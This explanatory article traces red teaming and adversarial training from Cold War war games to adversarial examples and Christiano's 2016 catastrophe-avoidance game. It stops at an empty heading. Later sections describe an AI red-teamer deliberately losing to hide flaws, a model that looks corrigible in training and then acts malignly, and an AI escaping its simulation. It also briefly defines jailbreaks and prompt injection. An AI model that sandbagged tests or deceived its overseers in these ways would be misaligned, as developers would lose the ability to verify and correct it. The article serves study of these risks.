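# Red teaming as adversarial training: what the two terms mean in machine learning safety

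## Where the two terms come from

Red teaming and adversarial training both use deliberate attacks to make a machine learning system safer. In red teaming, a red team made up of people, an AI, or both attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find failures. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs that an adversary chose because the model fails on them. "Red team" began as a military term and came to machine learning through computer security. "Adversarial training" originated in machine learning research on image classifiers in the 2010s. In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed red teaming as a form of adversarial training. People who work on AI safety now use "red teaming" for quite different activities.

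If a company says its new chatbot "was red teamed" before release, a reader can't tell who or what attacked the model. Thirty hired specialists may have typed questions for a month, or a second language model may have generated a million prompts overnight. The reader also can't tell whether the company trained the model on the failures before shipping it or only listed them. Without retraining or some other fix, the failures are still in the product. If the company did retrain the model, the red team attacked an earlier version than the one on sale, and the list of failures may no longer describe the product.

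Public uses of the term "red teaming" have been ambiguous. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a red teaming competition at the hacker conference DEF CON. Thousands of attendees signed up to make eight language models misbehave, such as by confidently giving a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a (fake) credit card number. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that the competition gave the impression that red teaming an AI mostly means writing clever prompts, as did the announcement that expert "red teams" had tested OpenAI's GPT-4. Google, meanwhile, was also using the term for attempts to copy a model or plant a hidden trigger in it. Some of the competition's organisers acknowledged that their own usage was ambiguous.

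### Red teams before machine learning

The "red" in red teaming comes from Cold War war games, in which American planners gave red to the enemy and blue to their own side. In the Pentagon's Sigma games of the 1960s, senior officials played foreign governments to rehearse the war in Vietnam, and the Red Team sometimes had separate groups for China, North Vietnam, the Viet Cong and the Soviet Union. WTOP (2026) reports that the World Economic Forum credits the Cold War US military with helping to popularise the idea of designating an enemy team to expose weaknesses before a real adversary does.

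One of the longest-lived red teams dates from the early 1970s, when the US Navy set up a programme to work out how the Soviet Union might threaten its ballistic missile submarines. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, attributes the red team's survival partly to money and good staff, and partly to its access and independence. Its members could see the details of the submarine programme, were free to criticise it, and answered to a senior official outside that programme's management who had the power to act on their findings.

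The Board defined a red team broadly, as a group that an enterprise sets up to challenge itself. The definition included devil's advocates and advisory boards as well as groups that imitate an enemy. Computer security, and later machine learning, mostly used the term for this last kind. The Board's chairman called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best", and the review lists the usual ways they fail. The team loses its independence to the bureaucracy, or works too far from the decisions for anyone to use its findings. A team meant to imitate a foreign adversary may also reproduce its own side's habits of thought, an error that a University at Albany glossary (2019) calls "mirror-imaging".

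Sandoz (2001), in *Red Teaming*, concluded from a military experiment that the enemy also has to adapt. He headed the red team in the experiment, which ran in 1999 and 2000 and dealt with finding and destroying mobile missile launchers. His team developed an imagined missile force set in about 2015 and invented counters to the attacks on it. He argued that a red team, which is "not a scripted opponent", changes its play as the blue side changes, and so forces the blue side to improve its ideas or discard them.

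By then the method had reached computer networks. In June 1997 the Defense Department ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs it from declassified documents. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA) played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces. Using off-the-shelf equipment and tools publicly available on the internet, it got far enough into the department's networks to seriously degrade military command and control. Keith Abernethy, the team's chief targeting officer, recalled that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his side had used only about 30% of what it had.

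The security profession defines red teaming as a way to improve defences. The *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies "a group of people" with authority to emulate an attacker, and gives the team's objective as better security for the enterprise. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* describes the blue team as the group that defends the enterprise's information systems against the mock attackers. The University at Albany glossary also defines red teaming as including the use of the results to inform or improve the defence. Red teaming therefore aimed at improvement long before anyone applied it to AI, but people made the improvements themselves. The red team reported, the owner decided what to do, and somebody then rewrote a plan or reconfigured a network.

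### Adversarial examples

Adversarial training grew out of an odd finding in image recognition research. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image $x$ that a neural network $f$ classified correctly and chose a wrong label $l$. They then searched for the smallest change to the pixels, $r$, that would make the network output that label, so that $f(x+r)=l$, with every pixel still in its permitted range. An optimisation algorithm found approximate solutions for every sample on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. Changes of this kind made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label a whole set of ordinary pictures "ostrich".

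They named such inputs "adversarial examples". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* still uses the term in this narrow sense in 2026, for a natural-looking input made by slightly altering a real one so that the model errs. More loosely, the term means any input that an adversary chose in order to make a model fail.

Random noise is less effective than adversarial changes at fooling a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. It got none right after adversarial changes less than a tenth as large. Many of the adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on entirely different images, so the weakness wasn't specific to one network.

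The same paper contains the first step towards adversarial training. The researchers kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data. A small network trained this way misclassified fewer than 1.2% of ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with one standard safeguard against overfitting and around 1.3% with another. The error rate improved only when the researchers also generated adversarial examples for the network's internal layers. They wanted to make the classifier more accurate on ordinary digits, and they compared the procedure to hard-negative mining, an older computer vision technique that finds the training cases a model gets wrong and gives them more weight.

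Finding each example took a slow search, which made the procedure impractical at scale. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method. A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the loss. The method moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

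$$\text{change} = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This took little enough computation to repeat throughout training, always against the current version of the network. One type of network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial digits before adversarial training and 17.9% after it. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of network on digits with random noise of the same maximum size. Its error on adversarial digits stayed high, at 86.2% with one sort of noise and 90.4% with another. This comparison is the paper's best argument for using an adversary, because it shows that the improvement came almost entirely from choosing the worst change of a given size.

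They also noticed that nobody has to label the altered pictures. Training needs a correct answer for every input, and normally a person supplies it. But as a rule of thumb, an altered picture of a 3 is still a picture of a 3, so it can keep the original's label. This doesn't work for a chatbot, because a small change to a question can change what a good answer would be. Someone or something has to judge whether the chatbot's answer counts as a failure.

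### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the mathematical form that most later work starts from:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The symbols mean the following:

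- $x$ is an input (for an image, the list of its pixel values), and $y$ is its correct label.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the pairs $(x,y)$ come, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such pairs.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $\delta$ is the change that the adversary adds to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes open to it, typically every change that moves no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$.
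- $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ is the loss of the model with parameters $\theta$ on the altered input, when $y$ is the right answer.
- $\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}$ picks the permitted change that makes this loss largest.
- $\rho(\theta)$ is the result: the average loss when the adversary does its worst on every input. $\min_\theta$ tells training to find the parameters that make it smallest.

Without $\delta$ and the maximum, this is the objective of ordinary training. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that the maximum is inside the minimum, so the adversary chooses $\delta$ second, with full knowledge of the parameters. A defence that works only when the attacker does not know about it therefore scores badly on this objective.

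Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with an attack called projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point inside $\mathcal{S}$, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest point in $\mathcal{S}$ if the step went outside, and repeats. They used 40 steps for handwritten digits and 7 for colour photographs. The training algorithm then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered images, and the attack runs again on the next batch against the updated parameters.

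The "adversary" in adversarial training is a few lines of code. Mądry and colleagues define adversaries as "efficient algorithms" that find misclassified inputs close to a given one. No person chooses the attacks or has to imagine what an enemy might want.

A classifier with three inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let its weights be $(2, -1, 3)$. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products, and outputs the label "+1" if the total is positive and "−1" if it is negative. The input $(0.5, 0.2, 0.1)$, whose correct label is +1, scores

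$$2(0.5) - 1(0.2) + 3(0.1) = 1.1.$$

Suppose the adversary can change each coordinate by at most 0.2. It does the most damage by moving each coordinate against the sign of its weight, so the first goes down, the second up, and the third down. This lowers the score by $0.2 \times (2+1+3) = 1.2$. The altered input is $(0.3, 0.4, -0.1)$, with a score of $-0.1$, so the label flips. For a linear classifier, this change solves the inner maximization exactly, and the fast gradient sign method finds it in one step.

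Adversarial training now presents the altered input with its original label, +1. With the usual logistic loss and a step size of 1, one training step adds about 0.525 times the altered input to the weights, which become roughly $(2.16, -0.79, 2.95)$. The original input now scores 1.22. The absolute values of the weights sum to 5.90, so the adversary can lower the score by at most $0.2 \times 5.90 = 1.18$. This leaves a worst-case score of about $+0.04$, so the adversary can't flip the label. The third weight shrank because its input, 0.1, is smaller than the permitted change of 0.2, which lets the adversary reverse the sign of its contribution. The first weight grew because its input stays positive even under attack.

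An ordinary training step on the unaltered input would also have raised its score, to about 1.17. But it would have enlarged the first and third weights by more than it shrank the second, bringing the sum of the weights' sizes to 6.10. The adversary could then lower the score by 1.22, which would still flip the label.

With three inputs the adversary needed a fairly large change, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that many tiny changes add up. If the average weight still has size 2 but the input is one of their 784-pixel digit images, changing each pixel by less than 0.001 moves the score by the same 1.2. They tried the attack on a real linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s, and changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

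They argued that deep networks behave enough like linear models to be vulnerable for the same reason. That claim has held up less well, since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic above is exact for a linear classifier but at best an intuition for deep networks.

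The full procedure works very well on handwritten digits. An ordinary network classified 99.2% of test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. The procedure works much less well on colour photographs. It cut accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the network classified only 45.8% correctly under attack. Mądry and colleagues called this "still far from satisfactory".

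They also found that, when large changes to the images were permitted, networks trained only against the weaker fast gradient sign method learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. This casts some doubt on the earlier drop from 89.4% to 17.9%, since Goodfellow and colleagues had measured it with the same quick attack they trained on. Training against a strong adversary could also fail when the network was small, and some small networks learned to output the same label for every image.

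If the worst-case loss is small everywhere, the objective guarantees that no change in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the model. In practice, the guarantee depends on the attack finding something close to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and always ended at similar losses. This is decent evidence that the attack comes close, though they conceded that isolated worse points might exist. The guarantee also covers only changes in $\mathcal{S}$. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, which reports cutting a digit classifier's error under attack from 71% to 2.8%, warns that such a model will not resist a completely different kind of attack. It describes the set that matters, all the images that look reasonably the same to a person, as extremely hard to characterise. For a chatbot, the corresponding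 set would be something like every message that anyone might send.

### Testing without training, and some further terms

A developer can search for failures only to measure or judge a system, without training on them. This is adversarial evaluation, which laws often call adversarial testing. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019), written for the AI company DeepMind, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues treated adversarial testing and robust training as separate problems, and compared the testing to red teaming. They wanted it to catch natural failures as well as malicious ones. In one experiment, agents navigated mazes as well as people did on average, but failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes that random testing would almost never have found. From 2023 onwards, official definitions of red teaming mostly described adversarial testing of this kind.

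Two more terms recur in work on language models. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that somebody places in a model's input to replace the instructions it should follow, such as a command to forward the user's emails, hidden in a web page that an AI assistant reads. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a prompt injection.

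The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which an attack produces the intended failure. If 12 of 200 prompts produce a forbidden answer, the rate is 6%. The rate depends on which prompts the attacker tried, how many attempts they had per case, and who judged the answers, so rates from different tests are rarely comparable.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This method can train a defender (the model under attack) to refuse harmful requests, or train an attacker by rewarding every prompt that makes the defender fail.

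Readers can better understand what an author means by "red teaming" by asking who attacks, what they attack, and what happens to the failures they find. In Eligible Receiver 97, NSA specialists attacked networks and the people who defended them. In work by Mądry and colleagues, an algorithm attacks an image classifier by choosing from a fixed set of small changes to the image. The failures from the exercise went into briefings, and a new joint command for defending the military's computer networks followed in December 1998, eighteen months after the exercise. Adversarial training uses the failures directly to make the next adjustment to the classifier's weights, without anyone needing to examine them.

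## 2016: red teaming proposed as a form of adversarial training

On 28 May 2016, Christiano published two connected blog posts, *Learning with catastrophes* and *Red teams*. At the time, work on adversarial training dealt mainly with small changes to images, and Mądry and colleagues put it into its min-max form a year later. Christiano instead wanted to use an adversary to make sure that an AI system never does anything disastrous.

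He called an event a catastrophe if even one occurrence would be too many. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Ordinary machine learning handles such events badly because it optimizes for average performance. A car that fails on one trip in a million has an excellent average, but a fleet making ten million trips a year would have ten catastrophes a year. Giving each catastrophe a very low score and then training as usual doesn't solve this. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a later post on the same problem, points out that the developer would still have a guarantee only about the average, and that this guarantee would no longer hold if the system met situations after release that differed from those in training.

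### The model

In Christiano's model, an agent, A, interacts with an environment over a series of episodes. For the car, an episode might be one trip. Each episode produces a reward $r \in [0, 1]$ and a transcript, $\tau$, of what the agent observed and did. The agent should quickly learn to earn high rewards. Labelling pictures is the special case in which each transcript consists of a single input and its label.

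A judge, which Christiano called an "oracle", decides whether a transcript is catastrophic. This could be a quality-assurance analyst who reads transcripts. The judge should call a transcript catastrophic only if it meets two conditions:

- The agent made a catastrophically bad decision.
- The agent's observations are plausible, in the sense that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them.

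The plausibility condition stops an adversary from using unrealistic inputs to make the car crash. Without it, an adversary could feed the car's cameras a street that looks empty until the moment of impact, and the developers would train the car on a situation no driver could handle.

Developers can consult the judge during training but not in deployment, because a moving car, for example, can't wait for an analyst to approve each turn. The judge can also assess invented transcripts, so training can start before the agent has any contact with the real world. One commenter on the post, avturchin, suggested training a second network to imitate the judge and installing it in the agent, so the agent could use it to check its plans. But this network would also be a learned model, and might fail on unusual inputs as the agent does.

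If any real episode produces a catastrophic transcript, the attempt has failed. Christiano therefore measured a learning algorithm by its probability of catastrophic failure and by the total reward it earns if no such failure occurs. The second measure is needed because a car that never leaves the garage is safe but earns no reward. The goal is for the algorithm to do as well as the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) that never makes a catastrophic decision.

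He also described a batch version, in which the agent first trains on many episodes where catastrophes carry no penalty, and only its behaviour afterwards counts. This fits a car that learns in a simulator, but it assumes that failures in the simulator do no harm outside it. *Online Learning 2*, a later post on catastrophes in learning, warns that an AI system able to escape its simulation would break this assumption, and developers could then no longer tolerate failures during training.

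A human analyst can judge a weak system, but a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person. For powerful systems, Christiano wanted a judge made up of people and AI that was more competent than the system being trained. This judge would also need to know enough about the system's reasons for a decision to assess that decision, a research problem he called "informed oversight".

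### Searching every environment

With unlimited access to the judge and unlimited computing power, the problem has a simple solution. Before each real episode, the developers do the following:

1. They run A in every possible environment and show the judge each transcript.
2. If the judge finds a catastrophic transcript, they add it to A's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.

A enters the real episode only after a complete search finds nothing. The worst reward in a real episode is 0, so a reward of −1 makes a catastrophe worse than any ordinary failure.

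Christiano claimed it is easy to prove that this process converges if A is a competent learner. The number of catastrophic transcripts the developers have to add is at most the time A needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. He gave no written proof, but the reasoning is fairly intuitive. A's learning algorithm treats an invented catastrophe like any other bad experience. A competent learner needs only a limited number of bad experiences before it does about as well as the best catastrophe-free policy, and each pass through step 2 supplies one.

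A toy example, which is not Christiano's, shows how small the number can be. Suppose the car has to answer a single yes/no question, whether it may speed up, and there are 1,024 candidate rules for answering it. One of the rules is safe, meaning that it gives the right answer in every situation, but the learner doesn't know which. The learner lets all the rules vote and goes with the majority. Whenever the search turns up a situation in which the majority is wrong, the learner strikes out every rule that voted for the wrong answer, which is at least half of those left. At most 512 rules remain after one error, 256 after two, and one after ten. The safe rule never votes for a wrong answer, so it is the survivor. The learner therefore makes at most

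$$\log_2 1024 = 10$$

errors, no matter how cleverly the adversary picks the situations.

Learning theorists call this method the halving algorithm. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024) traces its use in proving such limits to work by Littlestone in 1988. Littlestone's setting closely resembles Christiano's. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) describes it as a game between a learner and an adversary, in which a limit on the learner's mistakes must hold for any strategy the adversary uses.

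The limit covers only the number of errors, not the work of finding and learning from them. A straightforward version of halving must check every surviving rule in each round, which is trivial for 1,024 rules. But a small neural network with a million 16-bit parameters has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. The limit is then 16 million errors, but no computer could ever check that many settings to compute the vote.

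Christiano worried mainly about the exhaustive search in step 1, because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If an episode has 100 moments and the agent can observe only one of two things at each, there are $2^{100}$ possible observation sequences, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A real car's camera can show far more than two things at each moment. Even in the two-observation case, checking a billion sequences per second would take roughly 40 trillion years, and the developers would have to start again after every catastrophe they found.

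### The assumption that a safe policy exists

The convergence argument requires that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. In the toy example, one of the 1,024 rules must be safe. Otherwise the learner may strike out every rule. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) deals with that case by switching to a weighted vote that takes each rule's past mistakes into account. This limits how much worse the learner does than the best available rule. That guarantee is reasonable for most prediction problems but poor for catastrophes, because the best available rule may itself cause some.

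Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, called the assumption "somewhat strong" in a comment on Christiano's January 2019 repost on the forum LessWrong. If the environment can do anything a computer could calculate, and the judge looks only at outcomes, then for any outcome the judge would call catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does. For instance, if the judge objects whenever the car hits a pedestrian, some environment contains a pedestrian who throws himself at the car wherever it goes. The exhaustive search would find such an environment every time, so the training would never end.

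Shah saw two ways to rescue the assumption. The developers could limit what the environment can do, or the judge could consider the agent's actions as well as the outcomes. Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that Christiano's judge already sees the actions and requires both a bad decision and plausible observations. Shah answered that he knew this and was asking what such a judge would have to do in practice. He suspected it would have to decide whether the agent's actions were *knowably* going to cause something bad.

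A judge of that kind would excuse a car that was driving slowly and braked in time for any normal pedestrian, and condemn one doing 65 mph. It is much more plausible that a safe policy exists under this judge. But the training would then cover only disasters that the agent could have foreseen, which is less than the post's opening seems to promise. Rmoehn defended this narrower aim by arguing that an agent punished for every disaster would spend its resources on predicting and preventing disasters and neglect its actual task. The two agreed that the post should have stated that the judge must be able to tell whether the agent is to blame. Shah's objection therefore does not refute the model, but it shifts much of the difficulty from the agent to the judge.

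Shah thought that a judge who looks at actions would be training the agent for "robust corrigibility", where a corrigible AI is one that helps people oversee and correct it. He had also doubted whether developers need to train against catastrophes, since even a corrigible agent of low ability would probably know enough to avoid them. Shah accepted Wei Dai's reply that without such training, developers could end up with an agent that looks corrigible during training but does something malign after deployment.

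### The game between A and B

Since nobody can search every environment, Christiano proposed replacing the search with a second agent, B, that learns to look in the right places. A and B take turns, with A choosing actions as usual and B choosing what A observes, so that B plays the part of the environment. B wins if the judge calls the resulting transcript catastrophic, and otherwise A wins. Before each real episode the developers choose a number N and run the following procedure:

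1. They set a counter, $i$, to 0.
2. A and B play one game and produce a transcript $\tau$.
3. If $\tau$ is catastrophic, they add it to A's training data with a reward of −1 and to B's with a reward of +1. They then go back to step 1.
4. If $\tau$ is not catastrophic, they add it to B's training data with a reward of −1.
5. If $i$ is less than N, they increase $i$ by one and go back to step 2. Otherwise A moves on to the real episode.

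A single win for B resets the counter, so A's safe games have to be consecutive. (Taken literally, the steps require N + 1 safe games in a row, although the post gives the number as N.) B learns from every game, while A learns only from the games it loses. A therefore learns nothing about earning rewards from the game and has to learn that in the real episodes. B also has to learn what the judge considers plausible, because it gets no credit for a disaster that the judge attributes to impossible observations.

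A run of N games without a catastrophe is stronger evidence that A is safe when N is larger. Suppose that N is 100 and that B would cause a catastrophe in 1% of games. If neither agent changed between games, A would still complete all 100 without a catastrophe about 37% of the time. With a failure rate of 3%, it would do so about 5% of the time. Increasing N makes such lucky runs rarer, but it doesn't help with catastrophes that B hasn't learned to cause. Christiano hoped that B would be good enough at the game that, once it could no longer produce a catastrophe, the real environment couldn't either.

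Christiano wrote that the process "is an example of adversarial training", and referred readers to *Red teams* for a longer discussion. There he also described red teams as part of training, and he had in mind far stronger adversaries than researchers were then using. On this view, a red team does the same job as the adversary inside a training algorithm. A red team that only reports its findings, as the National Security Agency's did in 1997, would leave out the training. Christiano thought the idea had serious problems and could not work on its own, although it might work in combination with other techniques.

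### Differences from adversarial training on images

The game and the image-classification method have the same loop, but they differ in which inputs the adversary may use. Mądry and colleagues start with a labelled picture and let the adversary change each pixel by up to a small fixed amount. They treat this limit as a stand-in for what a person would see as similar, and call for better measures of similarity. In the game, B may produce any sequence of observations that the judge finds plausible, with no starting picture and no limit on the size of changes.

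In 2018 two groups gave inputs of this wider kind a name, "unrestricted adversarial examples". Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, illustrated the difference with a stop sign. An attacker limited to small changes can put stickers on an existing sign. An unrestricted attacker can manufacture a new sign, with a different font or size, that people still recognise as a stop sign and the classifier doesn't. The formal definition is short:

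$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer for the image $x$, $o(x)$ is the answer a human judge would give, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of images that look realistic to people. The older, narrower definition also requires $x to lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of a test image that has the same true label and that the classifier gets right, so every adversarial example in the narrow sense is also an unrestricted one. The formula closely matches Christiano's two conditions, with $x \in \mathcal{O}$ requiring the input to be plausible and $o(x) \neq f(x)$ representing the bad decision.

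Song and colleagues also showed that defenses against small changes offer little protection against unrestricted attacks. They trained an image generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a chosen digit, then searched for numbers that produced pictures the classifier got wrong. One classifier they attacked had been mathematically proven to resist any change of up to a tenth of the brightness range on 94.2% of test digits. For each digit, they made 1,000 pictures that fooled this classifier, and asked five crowd workers to label each picture. The majority label matched the intended digit for 88.8% of the pictures, ranging from 57.3% for ones to 96.3% for eights. As they acknowledged, these results did not contradict the proof, which covered only small changes.

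The new term still has no settled meaning. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate such attacks, criticizes the literature as imprecise. For simplicity, it adopts a definition in which the attacker must start with an original image and alter it. This definition excludes the pictures that Song and colleagues generated from scratch, and it would exclude most of what B does.

The adversary, B, can produce any input instead of altering a labeled example, so there is no existing label to reuse and the judge has to examine every game. The judge's verdict also carries less information than a label, because a label gives the correct answer, while a reward of −1 indicates only that A's decisions were unacceptable.

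Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) faced the effort of judging such inputs when they proposed a contest around them in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Christiano and Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method, were among the co-authors. Defenders submit a model that labels pictures as "bird" or "bicycle" or declines to answer. Attackers get the complete model and its code, and may submit any picture. An attack succeeds if, for example, every human judge agrees that a picture is clearly a bird but the model confidently labels it a bicycle. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

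The organisers chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably tell them apart in any picture, and they excluded ambiguous pictures. Even so, they limited each team to 10 attacks a day because people had to check the results. The adversary that Mądry and colleagues used could attack every picture in every round of training because it needed no human judgment. Brown and colleagues also required models to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, since a model could otherwise avoid all confident mistakes by declining to classify anything. New entries also had to withstand every successful attack from earlier weeks, which gave defenders a good reason to train on those attacks.

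The two methods also have different standards for success. The min-max objective is an average over pictures, so resisting attacks on more of them counts as progress, whereas in Christiano's model a single catastrophe in a real episode is a complete failure.

This demands much more of the adversary. Mądry and colleagues could defend a fairly simple one by analogy with cryptography, which commonly assumes that an attacker has limited computing power. Their attacker follows the gradient of the loss, as do most successful optimisation methods in machine learning, and they conjectured that no other attacker relying only on gradients would do much better. Christiano could not appeal to a comparable limit. Failures in deployment aren't restricted to those that a particular search method would find, and a deployed system will encounter far more situations than B can try. B has to find the catastrophes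 before they happen in deployment, so the value of the procedure depends on who or what plays B.

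## 2016 to 2019: people or a stronger AI as the adversary

Christiano's choice of adversary depended on how capable the system in training was. He assumed a red team of people for systems weaker than people. Engineers, for example, can invent awkward traffic situations for a self-driving car because they understand traffic better than the car does. He wanted the red team for stronger systems, like the judge, to be more capable than the system, which in practice means people with AI help. In his proposal, AI therefore takes over more of the red team's work as the systems improve.

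The red team needs this strength to think of situations where the system would fail. The red team also depends on a strong judge, because if the judge mistakes a disaster for good behaviour, the system gets no correction and the red team gets no credit. Christiano wrote in February 2018 that such methods were much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the model in training. He thought safety researchers had been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined a model smarter than its overseer.

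An attacker may not need to be stronger than its target in every respect. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an analysis by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes attacks on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. The attacking program was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games. It only needed to learn one opponent's mistakes. But the rules of Go determine who won, so nobody had to judge the outcome. The result also shows only that an attacker trained with less computation can find one failure, whereas Christiano needed an attacker that would find all the catastrophic ones.

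### Amplification

Developers can't hire people who are more capable than a superhuman system, so Christiano proposed building the extra capability through a process he called amplification. A person breaks a hard question into parts, gives the parts to copies of a weaker model, and combines their answers. The person and the copies together should be able to answer harder questions than either could alone. The developers then train a new model to imitate the group, and copies of the new model help the person in the next round.

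Suppose the question is "In what situation would this car make an unacceptable decision?" The person might ask one copy which weather blinds the cameras, another which road users behave unpredictably, and a third how the car treats objects it can't identify. If every question is split into ten, three levels of splitting give 1,000 small questions. The hope is that each is easy enough for the weaker model to answer reliably. The amplified group can then act as red team and judge for the next model, as long as the group remains more capable than that model.

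One bad answer can spoil the whole. FAR.AI's analysis warns that if any part of the tree of questions goes wrong in an adversarial way, the error can spread to the rest. Suppose that each answer has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, that the errors are independent, and that any one of them ruins the result. With 100 small questions, the chance of a ruined result is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

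This is a worst case because a person might notice a strange answer and ask again. The same analysis also gives a reason for optimism, since a model that consults copies of itself has an incentive to avoid questions that would make the copies fail.

The Go program KataGo offers a rough test of whether consulting a model many times makes it robust. Before a move, KataGo can use its neural network to examine many possible continuations, which FAR.AI's analysis compares to amplification. The first attack won 99% of games against KataGo without this search, but lost once KataGo examined just 32 positions per move. A later attack won 76% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level. Amplification might be more sophisticated than game search, but it would also have to deal with a world far more complicated than a Go board.

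### The adversary's own aims

An AI that plays B is rewarded for causing catastrophes, but this doesn't necessarily make it dangerous, because being willing to attack on request is different from having bad aims. A security tester breaks into a client's network because the client asked, and then reports every way in. An AI attacker could likewise try hard to make A fail within the game without wanting to cause harm outside it. An AI that refuses to write any harmful prompt may be well-meaning and still useless as an attacker.

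An attacker that finds failures and hides them is more worrying. This worry is an inference from the 2016 game between A and B. A run of N games without a catastrophe is evidence of A's safety only if B was trying to win. If B wants A released with its flaws intact, B can lose on purpose. Its reward should discourage this, but training can reinforce only what B does. If B never causes a catastrophe, there is no successful attack to reward, and its deliberate losses look the same as a failure to find anything.

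For strong systems, Christiano's red team would need to be people together with something close to "a powerful aligned AI" (one whose aims match its developers' intentions). The attack algorithm that Mądry and colleagues used has no aims, so it doesn't need to be aligned. Alignment becomes necessary once an attacker is capable enough to consider what will happen after the game.

Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, discussed it in 2019 in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, where the adversary and the judge are both amplified versions of the model under test. If the model has bad aims, its amplified version may share them, which Hubinger called the recursion problem. He suggested keeping people in the process, at least at first, and using an older version of the model that the developers already trust. If the developers check often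 enough, the new model never gets far enough ahead of the old one to deceive it. When they find a problem, they can search the saved versions for the point where it began and retrain from just before it.

He also considered making the adversary a separate system with a very narrow job, such as proving theorems about the model. Its data might never be rich enough for it to learn complicated deception. The developers would still need some assurance about this system, but that might be easier to get than assurance about the original model.

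*Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, a 2024 Redwood Research essay by Buck Shlegeris, raises a similar concern about test-writing. If developers ask a model to write its own tests, it may deliberately include signs that they are tests. Developers might therefore have to use other, possibly weaker, models. This makes it hard to meet Christiano's requirement that the red team be stronger, because the most capable attacker available may be a copy of the system that the developers don't yet trust.

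An attacker with good aims can still be fooled. FAR.AI's analysis calls the system in training the main system and any AI that helps to train or check it a helper. It rates the risk that the main system will exploit its helper as low to medium when the helper only audits, as in adversarial testing, and as high when the main system trains on the helper's scores. The ratings are subjective, but the reasoning is sensible, because a test at the end of training gives the main system few chances to learn what fools the tester, while training against the helper rewards anything that fools it.

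For example, Papernot and colleagues found in 2017 that adversarial training against small changes could produce networks with "gradient masking". Such a network resists attacks that follow its own gradient, because the gradient near each input no longer points towards the mistakes. Attacks built on a different network still find those mistakes. The helper's results therefore indicate success although the main system is no more robust.

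### Inputs that no adversary can build

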